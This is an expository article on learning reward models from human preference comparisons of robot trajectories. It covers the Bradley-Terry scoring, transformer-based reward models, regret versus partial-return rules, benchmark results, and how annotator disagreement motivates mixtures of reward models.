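# Learning human preferences over trajectories with mixtures of reward models

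## Trajectories, preference labels and the standard reward model

Preference-based reward learning trains robots and other agents from people's comparisons of behaviour. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. A statistical model turns many such answers into a scoring function, and the agent then learns to behave in ways that score highly. The approach suits tasks such as walking naturally or tidying a kitchen, where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write it down as a formula over sensor readings.

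*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates the idea to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the version with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari game players from comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, and the experiments with real people took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

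Most of these methods fit one scoring function to everybody's answers, which is reasonable if people roughly agree on what good behaviour is. If they don't, one option is a mixture model, which fits several scoring functions and combines them with weights. This section describes the single-function version first because each part of a mixture has the same form.

### What people compare

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. For a robot arm the state might hold the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects, and the action might be a set of motor commands. A segment is a fixed-length piece of a trajectory, say $H$ steps long:

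$$\sigma = \big((s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), \dots, (s_H, a_H)\big)$$

People usually judge segments, because whole trajectories take a long time to watch. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole trajectories, using less than ten times as much human time.

The annotator sees two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and gives a preference label $y$. The label is 1 if the annotator prefers $\sigma^1$, 0 if they prefer $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie. Some studies also let people answer that they cannot compare the two, and drop those pairs from the data.

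Preference labels can come from sources other than people. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 methods for judging robot behaviour. In some, the labels come from a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text), and in others from a hand-written reward or from the distance to an expert's actions. They point out that "better" means something different in each case. A large pool of labels can therefore mix several standards even when no two people disagree.

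### From scores to preference probabilities

A reward model is a function, fitted to preference labels, that gives each trajectory or segment a score. In the standard version the model assigns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ to each step and adds the rewards up:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)$$

A per-step reward of this kind, which depends only on the current state and action, is Markovian. (Some later models let it depend on earlier steps too.) The Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for data on paired comparisons, then converts two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers the second segment:

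$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

For example, in a comparison of two four-step segments, the first earns rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5, and the second earns 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 1.0. The second total is higher by 0.5, and the logistic function of 0.5 is 0.622, so the model predicts that about 62 in 100 annotators will prefer the second segment.

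Fitting means adjusting $r$ until such predictions match the labels. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the second segment, which leaves $1-p$ for the first. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one label is

$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

and which training averages over the whole dataset. If the annotator in the example did prefer the second segment, the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. If the annotator preferred the first, it is $-\log 0.378 = 0.974$. A tie costs the average of the two, 0.724. The formula has no separate probability for a tie, so a tie counts as half a vote for each side, and its loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

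The slope of this loss with respect to the score difference is $p - y$. In the example, a label that agrees with the prediction gives a slope of $-0.378$, so training widens the gap a little. A label that disagrees gives $+0.622$, so training narrows the gap by a larger amount. Over many labels on the same pair, the slopes average to zero when the predicted probability equals the share of annotators who chose the second segment.

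Christiano and colleagues corrected for careless answers by assuming that a tenth of all answers are random, however easy the pair. This lowers the prediction in the example from 0.622 to 0.610 and caps every prediction at 0.95. A single mistaken answer on an easy pair therefore adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, whereas without the correction the amount has no upper limit.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Add 10 to both and they become 11.0 and 10.5; the difference is still 0.5 and the probability still 0.622. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. No quantity of preference labels can fix the zero point of the scale. (Multiplication is another matter: doubling both scores doubles the difference and lifts the probability to 0.731.)

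The reward's arbitrary zero point does not affect label prediction, but it can do damage once an agent acts on the reward, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows. The two segments in a pair normally have equal length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally and cannot be detected from the labels. Whole episodes, however, often vary in length. If an agent in a grid world gets a reward of $-1$ per step until it reaches a goal, its best course is to go straight there. If the reward is shifted to $+1$ per step, its best course is to avoid the goal forever, although every preference probability is unchanged. One common precaution is to make all episodes equally long.

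Liang and colleagues set a stricter rule for learned scores, which is that they are meaningful only for ranking items like those compared in training. The Bradley-Terry formula also gives a meaning to the size of the gap between two scores, but that size reflects how consistently annotators choose one segment over the other, which is different from how much better the segment is. A trivial flaw that every annotator notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that half of them miss.

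### From labels to a trained policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The usual route from labels to a policy has four steps.

1. Collect pairs. Researchers cut segments out of recorded behaviour, pair them up and ask annotators for labels.
2. Fit the reward model. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, with some labels kept back as a check. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, a study of simulated robots, keep back 10% and choose the version of the model with the lowest loss on those.
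3. Label the stored transitions. A transition is one recorded step: a state, an action and the state that followed. The fitted model assigns a reward to every transition in the store, including those that no annotator ever saw.
4. Train the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns a high total of learned reward. Yuan and colleagues use Implicit Q-Learning, which works from the stored data without new trials.

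This is the offline form, with a fixed store of behaviour and a fixed set of labels. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) follow the same order in *Preference Transformer*, another study of simulated control tasks. The offline form lets researchers train competing reward models on exactly the same labels, so a difference in results is easier to trace to the model. Christiano and colleagues instead ran all the steps at once, with the policy producing new behaviour while people compared clips of it and the reward model learned from their answers. This takes more human attention, but it lets people see and mark down behaviour that exploits a mistake in the current reward model.

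Such exploitation is a standing risk because the reward model is trained to pick the better of two segments, but the last step uses it to guide a policy's search for high-scoring behaviour. Some of what the policy finds may score highly only because the model is wrong there. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch between training and use can lead to poor policies. A reward model that predicts labels well is therefore a good start, but it does not guarantee good behaviour.

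### One banana, three shelves

Everything so far assumes that one scoring function can represent all the annotators. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case where it can't. A robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves, and the two people giving it feedback want different shelves. The middle shelf is the usual place for fruit, but it is full and something may fall off. The top shelf has some room, but the household keeps cooked meals there. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds toys.

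Invented scores can illustrate the problem. Suppose the first person values the middle shelf at 3, the top at 2 and the bottom at 0, while the second values the bottom at 3, the top at 2 and the middle at 0. Each answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula and supplies half the labels for every pair of shelves. The first person picks the middle over the bottom 95% of the time and the second does so 5% of the time, so the pooled labels split evenly. The first picks the top over the middle 27% of the time and the second 88%, which averages to 57%. The average for the top over the bottom is also 57%. A single reward model can fit all these averages perfectly by scoring the top shelf 0.30 above the other two.

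A robot trained on that reward puts the banana in with the cooked meals, which is neither person's first choice. That may be a decent compromise, but the model can't represent it as one, because it would learn the same scores from people who all had the same weak preference for the top shelf.

A mixture keeps the two standards apart. It contains several reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$, called components, and mixing weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that are non-negative and sum to one. The banana case would have two components, each with a weight of one half. Myers and colleagues use fixed weights, which represent the share of answers that comes from each component. Yuan and colleagues use a router, a small network that looks at the segment and sets the weights for it. Both methods infer which component produced which label during fitting, so they don't need a record of it. Many papers call the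 components experts or heads. A component need not correspond to one person, since one person may use more than one standard. Myers and colleagues give the example of a usually timid driver who gets more aggressive when in a hurry.

### Text responses and agent runs

Much of the research on reward models concerns language models, whose output can also be treated as a trajectory. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward comes at the end. Kaufmann and colleagues describe both this view and a simpler one that treats the entire response as one action with one reward. In both views, the reward model gives the finished response a single score, and the Bradley-Terry formula and the loss stay the same.

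Trajectory comparisons differ from text comparisons mainly in where the two items start. Two text responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore leaves every preference probability unchanged, even if the amount differs between prompts. So a text reward model never has to learn whether a good answer to one question beats a good answer to another.

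Robot segments generally begin in different states, so adding an amount that depends on the starting state can change the predicted preference. In the earlier example, two segments scored 1.0 and 0.5. If a model adds 1 to any segment that starts near the goal, and only the lower-scoring one does, its score rises to 1.5 and the predicted preference for the other drops from 0.622 to 0.378. A robot reward model therefore has to score segments from different starting states on one scale. Annotators have a harder task too, because they must decide how much a bad start should count against the robot. A robot segment is also cut from a longer run, while a text response is complete and can be of any length.

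Runs of software agents fall between the two. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test set of paired agent trajectories in which the assistant's messages alternate with tool calls and the tools' replies. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same task and tools, much as paired text responses start from the same prompt, but each trajectory has many steps, and an early action affects what is possible later.

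The amount of human labelling has also varied. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the reward model for InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from around the time of ChatGPT's release, trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Christiano's simulated robots learned from 700 human comparisons per task. Robot datasets have since grown much larger, and *Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model trained on a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot body. That model learns from both comparisons between trajectories and frame-by-frame labels of task progress.

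## Choosing how a single trajectory is scored

Every component of a mixture needs a rule for turning a trajectory into a score, and usually all the components share one. The rule comes first because if it can't represent something that annotators care about, their labels will look inconsistent, as if they disagreed, even when they all want the same thing.

The standard rule scores a trajectory by adding up one Markovian reward per step. Preference Transformer and PrefMMT use rewards that also depend on earlier steps, while the regret model compares the agent's choices with the best ones available. The evidence on all of these comes from simulated robots and grid worlds.

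### The equal sum

The equal sum of Markovian rewards takes the least computation to fit and use. A plain network (a few layers of simple units, with no memory) takes in one state and one action and returns a number. Kim and colleagues use a network with two layers of 256 units as a baseline. Because the network scores each step separately, it can label recordings of any length.

Using a Markovian reward means assuming that the present state and action contain everything relevant to the reward. Kim and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails, a simulated one-legged hopper that had to do two backflips in each jump. Halfway through the second flip, the hopper's position and speed are much the same as halfway through the first, so a reward computed from the present alone can't depend on how many flips the hopper has done. With 300 human comparisons, the hopper learned the double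 backflip from a history-dependent reward but not from a Markovian one. Adding a flip counter to the state should also work, but the designer would have to know in advance what to count.

The rule also gives every step equal weight. The network can still make a fall count more than an ordinary step, for example by giving the fall a reward of $-50$ and the ordinary step 0.1. But equal weighting causes problems when the importance of one step depends on others. A stumble may matter little if the robot recovers and reaches its goal, but a great deal if the robot ends up on its back.

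### Preference Transformer

Preference Transformer drops both assumptions. It scores a segment by a weighted sum of non-Markovian rewards:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

Here $\hat r_t$ depends on all the states and actions up to step $t$, and $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including the steps after $t$. The two segments' scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula as before.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its central operation, attention, lets the calculation for one step draw on other steps in proportion to their relevance. The first part of the network is causal, meaning that each step can draw only on itself and earlier steps. For each step $t$, it produces a list of numbers summarising the segment up to that step. A final attention layer converts each summary into a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a single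 number used as the reward $\hat r_t$.

The weights come from matching queries with keys. For each step $i$, the layer takes the dot product of $q_i$ with every key and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. Averaging the shares that step $t$ receives from all the queries gives its weight:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H} e^{q_i \cdot k_{t'}}}$$

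Suppose a segment has three steps with rewards 1, 1 and $-2$, the last being a fall. The three queries have attention weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) over these steps. Averaging over the queries gives weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the score is $0.2 + 0.2 - 1.2 = -0.8$. In the other segment, the robot stands still and earns 0 throughout. An equally weighted sum scores both segments 0 and predicts that annotators will split evenly. The attention-weighted score predicts that 31% will prefer the segment with the fall.

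Since the weights sum to one, the score is a weighted average, and the rewards have to be larger than in a plain sum to produce the same confidence. The weights are also redundant in principle, because the last reward already depends on the entire segment and could include any correction they supply. In practice, they presumably help the network find the important moments from a few hundred labels. Kim and colleagues show two example segments from a maze task in which the weights jump when the robot turns towards the goal or flips over.

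Kim and colleagues then discard the weights when training the policy. For each stored transition, they feed the last $H$ steps into the network and use only $\hat r_t$ as the reward. In the example above, falling and standing still both receive a total reward of 0, so these rewards don't discourage the policy from falling, even though the fitted model predicts that most people would mind the fall. It is unclear how often this happens with real data. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work.

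Another difficulty is that the policy normally chooses actions from the current state, without access to the history behind the reward. Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward as an input to the policy and its value estimates, but the average score on maze tasks fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They suspect the learning algorithm caused the drop, because other researchers had tuned its settings for Markovian problems.

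### Separate streams for states and actions

Preference Transformer treats a trajectory as a single sequence. In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that people also judge how states and actions fit together. In their example of a robot carrying an object, a smooth arc may be preferable if the object is fragile, but a direct path is fine if it is sturdy.

PrefMMT therefore splits each trajectory into a sequence of states and a sequence of actions. Each goes through its own three-layer causal transformer, which picks up patterns over time such as a change of direction or a jerky series of movements. A joint layer then connects the two by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from the other:

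$$z^{S} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{S} (K^{A})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right) V^{A}, \qquad z^{A} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{A} (K^{S})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right) V^{S}$$

The superscripts $S$ and $A$ mark states and actions, $d$ is the length of a key, and $M$ is a mask that blocks attention to future steps. The left-hand formula finds the present and earlier actions most relevant to each state, and the right-hand formula finds the present and earlier states most relevant to each action. After further processing, the network averages the two results into one reward per step.

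A plain network can also relate a state to the action taken in it, since it receives both. The two streams and the cross-attention add a direct link between, for example, the current grip force and how the object was lying twenty steps ago.

PrefMMT scores a trajectory by summing its predicted rewards, without separate importance weights, so the quantity fitted to the preference labels is closer to the one the policy later maximises. Like Preference Transformer, it still has one mismatch. During fitting, the reward for the tenth step of a segment depends on ten steps of history, but when the network later labels steps with rewards, it always takes a full window as input. PrefMoE, the mixture model by Yuan and colleagues, builds on PrefMMT's architecture.

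### Policy scores in 2023 and 2024

Both research groups judged their reward models mainly by the policies trained on them. They trained the policies offline with Implicit Q-Learning and scored them on the benchmark's own task reward, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The AntMaze tasks send a four-legged robot through a maze. The locomotion tasks, which Zhao's group calls Gym, use the hopper and a two-legged walker.

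The 2023 columns below come from Kim and colleagues and show averages over eight runs per task. The 2024 columns come from Zhao and colleagues, who ran each model five times with 100 labels per task. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

| Source of reward | AntMaze, 2023 | AntMaze, 2024 | Locomotion, 2023 | Locomotion, 2024 |
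|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian model | 20.2 | 17.3 | 62.4 | 69.5 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 9.4 | 71.0 | 66.9 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 41.1 | 83.7 | 83.0 |
| PrefMMT | – | 56.4 | – | 88.3 |
| Task reward, no labels | 58.8 | 48.8 | 84.4 | 76.0 |

Preference Transformer beats the Markovian model in all four columns, by a wide margin in the mazes. The 21-point locomotion gap in 2023 is less reliable because most of it comes from one hopper dataset, where the Markovian model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 across runs. On the other three datasets, the Markovian model averages 79.4 and Preference Transformer 83.5.

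A transformer helps less on robot arm tasks. In 2023, the Markovian model had a success rate of 72.8% and Preference Transformer 74.7%. In 2024, on Meta-World, a different set of arm tasks, the Markovian model scored 63.3%, Preference Transformer 62.3%, and PrefMMT 73.1%.

Kim and colleagues also trained the models on artificial labels, which a program produced by adding up the task reward over each segment. The equal sum of Markovian rewards is exactly the right rule for those labels, yet Preference Transformer still scored 50.0 in the mazes against 26.3 for the Markovian model. So a good part of its advantage there must come from something other than a better match to human judgement, and the maze results alone don't show that people judge behaviour by its history. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history produces a reward that is easier to learn from.

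In locomotion, by contrast, the two models scored almost the same with artificial labels (79.6 and 80.1), and the large gap appeared only with human labels. That fits the idea that people use a rule the equal sum can't capture, although the erratic hopper dataset accounts for much of this gap too.

Zhao and colleagues tested PrefMMT's two parts by removing each in turn. Its maze average fell to 37.8 without the cross-attention and to 37.9 without the separate encoders. Both figures are below Preference Transformer's 41.1, so neither part is an improvement by itself. The full model is also deeper than the 2023 Preference Transformer, which had a single causal layer, and Kim and colleagues mention that more layers can improve their model. Some of PrefMMT's lead may therefore come from its size.

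Task reward may also not be the right measure for a model of human preferences. Zhao and colleagues report that PrefMMT matched human labels better than a rival method on the tasks where the rival earned a higher score. A reward model can score lower because it accurately predicts the preferences of people who want something other than what the benchmark rewards.

### Plain networks against transformers

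Transformers have not helped in every study. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared Preference Transformer with a plain network on three locomotion datasets, each with 2,000 crowdworker-labelled comparisons between 200-step segments. The transformer's rewards led to worse policies and larger swings during training than the plain network's, so they built their method, DTR, on plain networks.

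To find the cause, they plotted the rewards for a hopper episode that lasted 712 steps and ended in a fall. The plain network's reward followed the jumps, landings and fall. The transformer's reward hardly changed with them, and for the first 600 steps it repeated every 200 steps.

Tu and colleagues attribute this to poor length extrapolation. A transformer learns a code for each position in its input, so one trained on 200-step segments has learned no codes for later positions. Episodes in these tasks can run to 1,000 steps, so feeding in a whole episode gives unreliable rewards. Cutting the episode into 200-step pieces makes the network start afresh at every cut, which produces the repetition.

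This is good evidence against one way of labelling long recordings but weaker evidence against transformers, because the original Preference Transformer paper slides a window along the episode and reads only the last $H$ steps for each reward. The input then never exceeds the training length, and there are no cuts to cause a repeating pattern. The sliding window takes a lot of computation, though, because with $H = 100$ the network processes about a hundred steps for every reward, while a plain network processes one.

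The labels also differed. Kim and colleagues labelled the data themselves because they expected crowdworkers to be noisier. A flexible model may perform well with a few hundred careful labels but poorly with thousands of careless ones, and neither experiment separates this possible effect of the labels from the effect of the window.

Preference Transformer's scores show how fragile comparisons between papers are. On antmaze-large-play, a large maze dataset, it scored 42.4 in its own paper and 18.2 in the PrefMMT paper. The first paper used 1,000 labels for this task and the second used 100, which may explain part of the drop. The policy training must also have differed, because policies trained on the task reward, without any labels, dropped from 48.8 to 35.6. On a second dataset from a large maze, with the same tenfold cut in labels, Preference Transformer's score fell only from 19.6 to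 16.7.

The LSTM is an even clearer example. It scored 62.9 on the antmaze-medium-play dataset in 2023 and 15.4 in 2024, although both groups used 100 labels from the same collection. Across the four maze tasks, it beat the Markovian model in the earlier paper but lost to it in the later one. Implementation differences can evidently affect results much more than the choice of scoring rule.

Even how rewards are processed between fitting and policy training can affect the results. Tu and colleagues fitted three networks, put their rewards on a common scale and averaged them. This raised one policy-learning algorithm's average locomotion score from 51.9 to 64.1, a bigger gain than PrefMMT's lead over Preference Transformer on locomotion. Another algorithm's average rose only from 73.3 to 74.2.

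Scoring rules can therefore be meaningfully ranked only within a single study that holds the labels, policy training and reward scaling fixed. Preference Transformer outperformed the Markovian model in mazes in two such studies, the second by a rival group. PrefMMT's lead has been shown in only one study, by its inventors. For a new task, a plain network is the sensible first choice, and a transformer is worth using when order or counting matters, as in the double backflip.

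### Regret and partial return

All the rules so far score a segment by what happens inside it. Knox and colleagues point out that people also care about where the segment leads. They describe two short clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another of a car that escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no damage and the second contains a little, so a sum of rewards favours the first, although most people would presumably choose the second.

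The sum of the rewards within a segment is its partial return. Regret measures instead how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total future reward that an ideal agent can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the same total if the agent first takes action $a$ and behaves ideally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

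Each term is zero for an ideal action and positive for any other. When the outcome of every action is certain, the intermediate values cancel and leave a simpler form:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \Big)$$

The difference in regret then takes the place of the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, with lower regret being better.

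Suppose an agent in a grid world starts five steps from a goal and receives a reward of $-1$ for each step until it reaches the goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of $-2$, so the partial return rule predicts an even split. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret rule therefore predicts that 98% of annotators will prefer the first.

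An ordinary equal-sum model can still fit such labels, because regret is also a sum over steps. In the grid, it would learn a reward of 0 for each step towards the goal and $-2$ for each step away. These values measure how bad each mistake is, whereas the annotator had in mind a reward of $-1$ for every step. The difference affects behaviour when the world changes. If someone builds a wall across the direct route, an agent that receives $-1$ per step will look for a way around, but an agent with the fitted rewards can push against the wall forever without penalty.

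### What unlimited labels can reveal

Knox and colleagues also compare how much the two kinds of preference reveal. They call a rule identifiable if unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments, all produced by that rule, are enough to recover a reward function with the same ideal policies as the true one. (The numbers themselves need not match.)

The regret rule has been proven identifiable. A model that fits unlimited labels perfectly must rank all segments in the same order as the true reward does. Regret can't be negative, and it is zero only for segments made up entirely of ideal actions, so only those segments rank at the top. Together they contain the ideal actions for each state, which determine the ideal policies. The proof holds whether or not the labels contain random errors.

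Partial return fails the test in three situations. The first is when every reward shifts by a constant in a task whose episodes vary in length, as the previous section described. The second is when segments are one step long. Many tasks use a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A one-step segment has no later rewards, so its labels contain no information about the discount factor.

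The remaining failure occurs even when annotators never make a mistake. Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Annotators who go by partial return rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their labels are the same whether or not the gamble is worth taking. Annotators who go by regret prefer the gamble even when it loses if the prize is 11, but prefer safety even to a win if the prize is 9.

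In theory, random errors make partial return workable, because the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate, but this may not help much in practice. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would choose safety over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 labels and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000, and no robot dataset has that many labels for one pair.

These proofs describe what labels would reveal if people followed one rule or the other. Whether people do is a separate question.

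### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It also loses 1 or 2 per move, depending on the road surface, gains 1 for each coin and loses 1 for each roadblock. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, taught them these values as dollar amounts and had them drive the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

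Because they had set the reward, they could compute the true partial return and the true regret of every segment. They only had to fit a scale for each rule, which they did with ten-fold cross-validation. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip.

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, but neither predicts them very well. The geometric mean probability given to the answer people chose is about 0.57 for regret, 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for the coin. In a more direct check, which compared only pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

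Knox and colleagues report that the rewards the regret rule recovered from human labels also led to better policies. The benefit was clearest with small training sets, and with enough labels both rules gave near-ideal policies.

The game was a favourable setting for the comparison because everyone knew the same reward and the researchers could calculate ideal play. For a real robot, computing regret means working out ideal behaviour under each candidate reward while the reward is still changing. Knox and colleagues avoid most of this computation by calculating in advance the totals that each policy in a set would accumulate for each feature of the game, such as moves, coins and sheep. They can then estimate the ideal value under any candidate reward by weighting those totals and taking roughly the best policy in the set. This works only if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and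 the set includes a nearly ideal policy.

Contrastive preference learning, a later method, starts from the regret rule and fits a policy directly to the labels without a reward model. In a 2024 comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that it did poorly, averaging 28.1 in the mazes and 37.6% on the Meta-World arm tasks, behind Preference Transformer on both. However, they left out its usual first stage of training and gave it 100 human labels, whereas its inventors had used thousands of artificial ones.

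Regret may also account for some of the evidence for history-dependent rewards. Kim and colleagues found that human labels often contradicted labels from the summed task reward. In one pair, the sum favoured a robot that was nearer the goal but lying on its back, and the human chose the other. Regret can explain that choice without memory, because the final state shows that the robot has flipped over and has poor prospects. Explaining the preference in the double backflip example does require memory. Kim and colleagues suggest combining their model with the regret rule.

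More recent experiments show that the rule people follow depends partly on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of delivery game and again told everyone the reward. When they displayed each segment's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it, people's labels agreed more with the displayed quantity. Training people to calculate one of the quantities had a similar effect. Rewording the question also changed answers, but less reliably.

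Regret seems closer to what people do unprompted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game, then collected labels in a spaceship game. Only the training in partial return carried over to the new game, perhaps because the regret training had tired people out. Yet the untrained group's labels fit regret better than the labels of the group trained in partial return fit partial return.

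Regret and change in expected return coincide when outcomes are certain, but they can differ when chance is involved. In the gamble with a prize of 11, losing involves no regret, because the gamble was the right choice. Someone who judges by the change in expected return would still rate the loss poorly, since the agent ended up 10.5 worse off than it could have expected at the start. The original delivery game had no chance events, so its labels can't show which of the two people care about.

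Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the choice of scoring method matters little for single text responses, because the whole response usually counts as one decision. It matters again for agents that act over many steps.

A mixture is harder to interpret when annotators share a reward but apply different rules to it. Suppose everyone wants the van to deliver quickly, but half of them judge each clip by the money earned in it and half by whether the driver chose well. Their labels will conflict on many pairs, and a mixture of equal-sum models may well fit them better with two components than with one. The second component would then reflect a difference in how people read the question, not in what they want the van to do.

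## Deciding whether one reward model is enough

Preference labels can conflict because annotators make mistakes, change their minds or want different things. Using more than one reward model helps mainly in the last case. These causes are hard, and sometimes impossible, to tell apart if the dataset records only the two segments and which one the annotator preferred.

### Error, inconsistency and different standards

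A random error, such as a misclick, is an answer the annotator would take back on a second look. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of all answers were random errors. These errors average out as labels accumulate.

One annotator can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. If two segments are about equally good, the annotator may choose either on different days, and the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for this. The annotator may also switch standards, like the driver who gets more aggressive when in a hurry, and one annotator who does this can be enough to justify two components.

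Annotators with different standards can disagree even when each is perfectly consistent. More labels then give a more precise estimate of how their answers split, but don't reduce the disagreement.

Suppose the labels for one pair of segments split 70 to 30. This could mean that 30% of people firmly prefer the second segment, or that everyone picks it 30% of the time. Asking the same people again can distinguish these cases, while asking new people only makes the estimate of the split more precise. People with firm views repeat their first answer. If everyone has the same 70:30 tendency, a person's second answer matches their first only 58% of the time, which is also how often two different people agree. The useful measure is therefore how much more often people repeat their own answer than match someone else's.

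If researchers know who gave each label, they can run a similar check without repeated pairs. If a person's labels on some pairs help predict the same person's labels on other pairs, that person has a stable standard. To separate carelessness from close calls, researchers can include a few obvious pairs, such as a robot that walks and one that falls, because careless annotators get those wrong too. To detect whether an annotator switches standards, they also need to know when or in what situation the annotator gave each answer.

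*VariErr NLI* (2024) tries to separate error from real disagreement in natural language inference, a text task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, then judged their own explanations and each other's. A label counted as an error if annotators no longer stood by it. The average item still had 1.50 different labels after annotators had checked their own, and 1.28 after they had checked each other's, so only some of the original disagreement was error. The items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so ordinary text should produce less disagreement.

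Later studies of the same labels found stable differences between the four people. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), agreement between any two of them ranged from 0.31 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another chose "contradiction" more often than the others did. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation into item difficulty, lasting differences between annotators, and particular pairs of annotators who tend to agree or clash. It concludes that most of the disagreement is systematic. However, these annotators labeled sentences, which is a different task from comparing two robot segments.

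### What Uni-RLHF's labels show

The crowdsourced labels used to test PrefMoE come from a public collection described in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024). About 100 paid annotators provided the labels, and none of them had worked on robotics or reinforcement learning. The tasks include walking robots, mazes, a robot hand, Atari games and simulated driving, and most have 2,000 labelled pairs.

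The instructions gave annotators a standard to apply. For the two-legged walker, the stated goal was to get as far to the right as possible while using little energy. Annotators had to prefer a robot that walked normally to one that was about to fall or was walking on one leg, even if the abnormal one had travelled further. If both robots walked normally, the one that travelled further was better. If neither did, the better one was whichever kept a normal posture for longer or travelled further. The driving instructions were even stricter. They listed rules in order of priority, and annotators could declare a tie if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second.

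Annotators also saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. During collection, the researchers compared some answers with expert labels and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. They tested the procedure on 300 expert-labelled segments from a left-turn driving task. The examples and the filter each raised accuracy, and with both, the annotators agreed with the experts 98% of the time.

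That figure shows that people can follow a clear rule. It is little evidence of how far they would agree on their own, since the procedure teaches one standard and removes people who don't apply it. Yuan and colleagues present their mixture, PrefMoE, as a remedy for disagreement between annotators and inconsistency within each annotator's answers. The Uni-RLHF paper reports no repeated labels and no rate of agreement between annotators, so it gives no way to tell how common either problem is. It describes each stored label as two segments and an answer, but a record of who answered may exist, because one PrefMoE experiment draws labels from subsets of 10 to 100 annotators.

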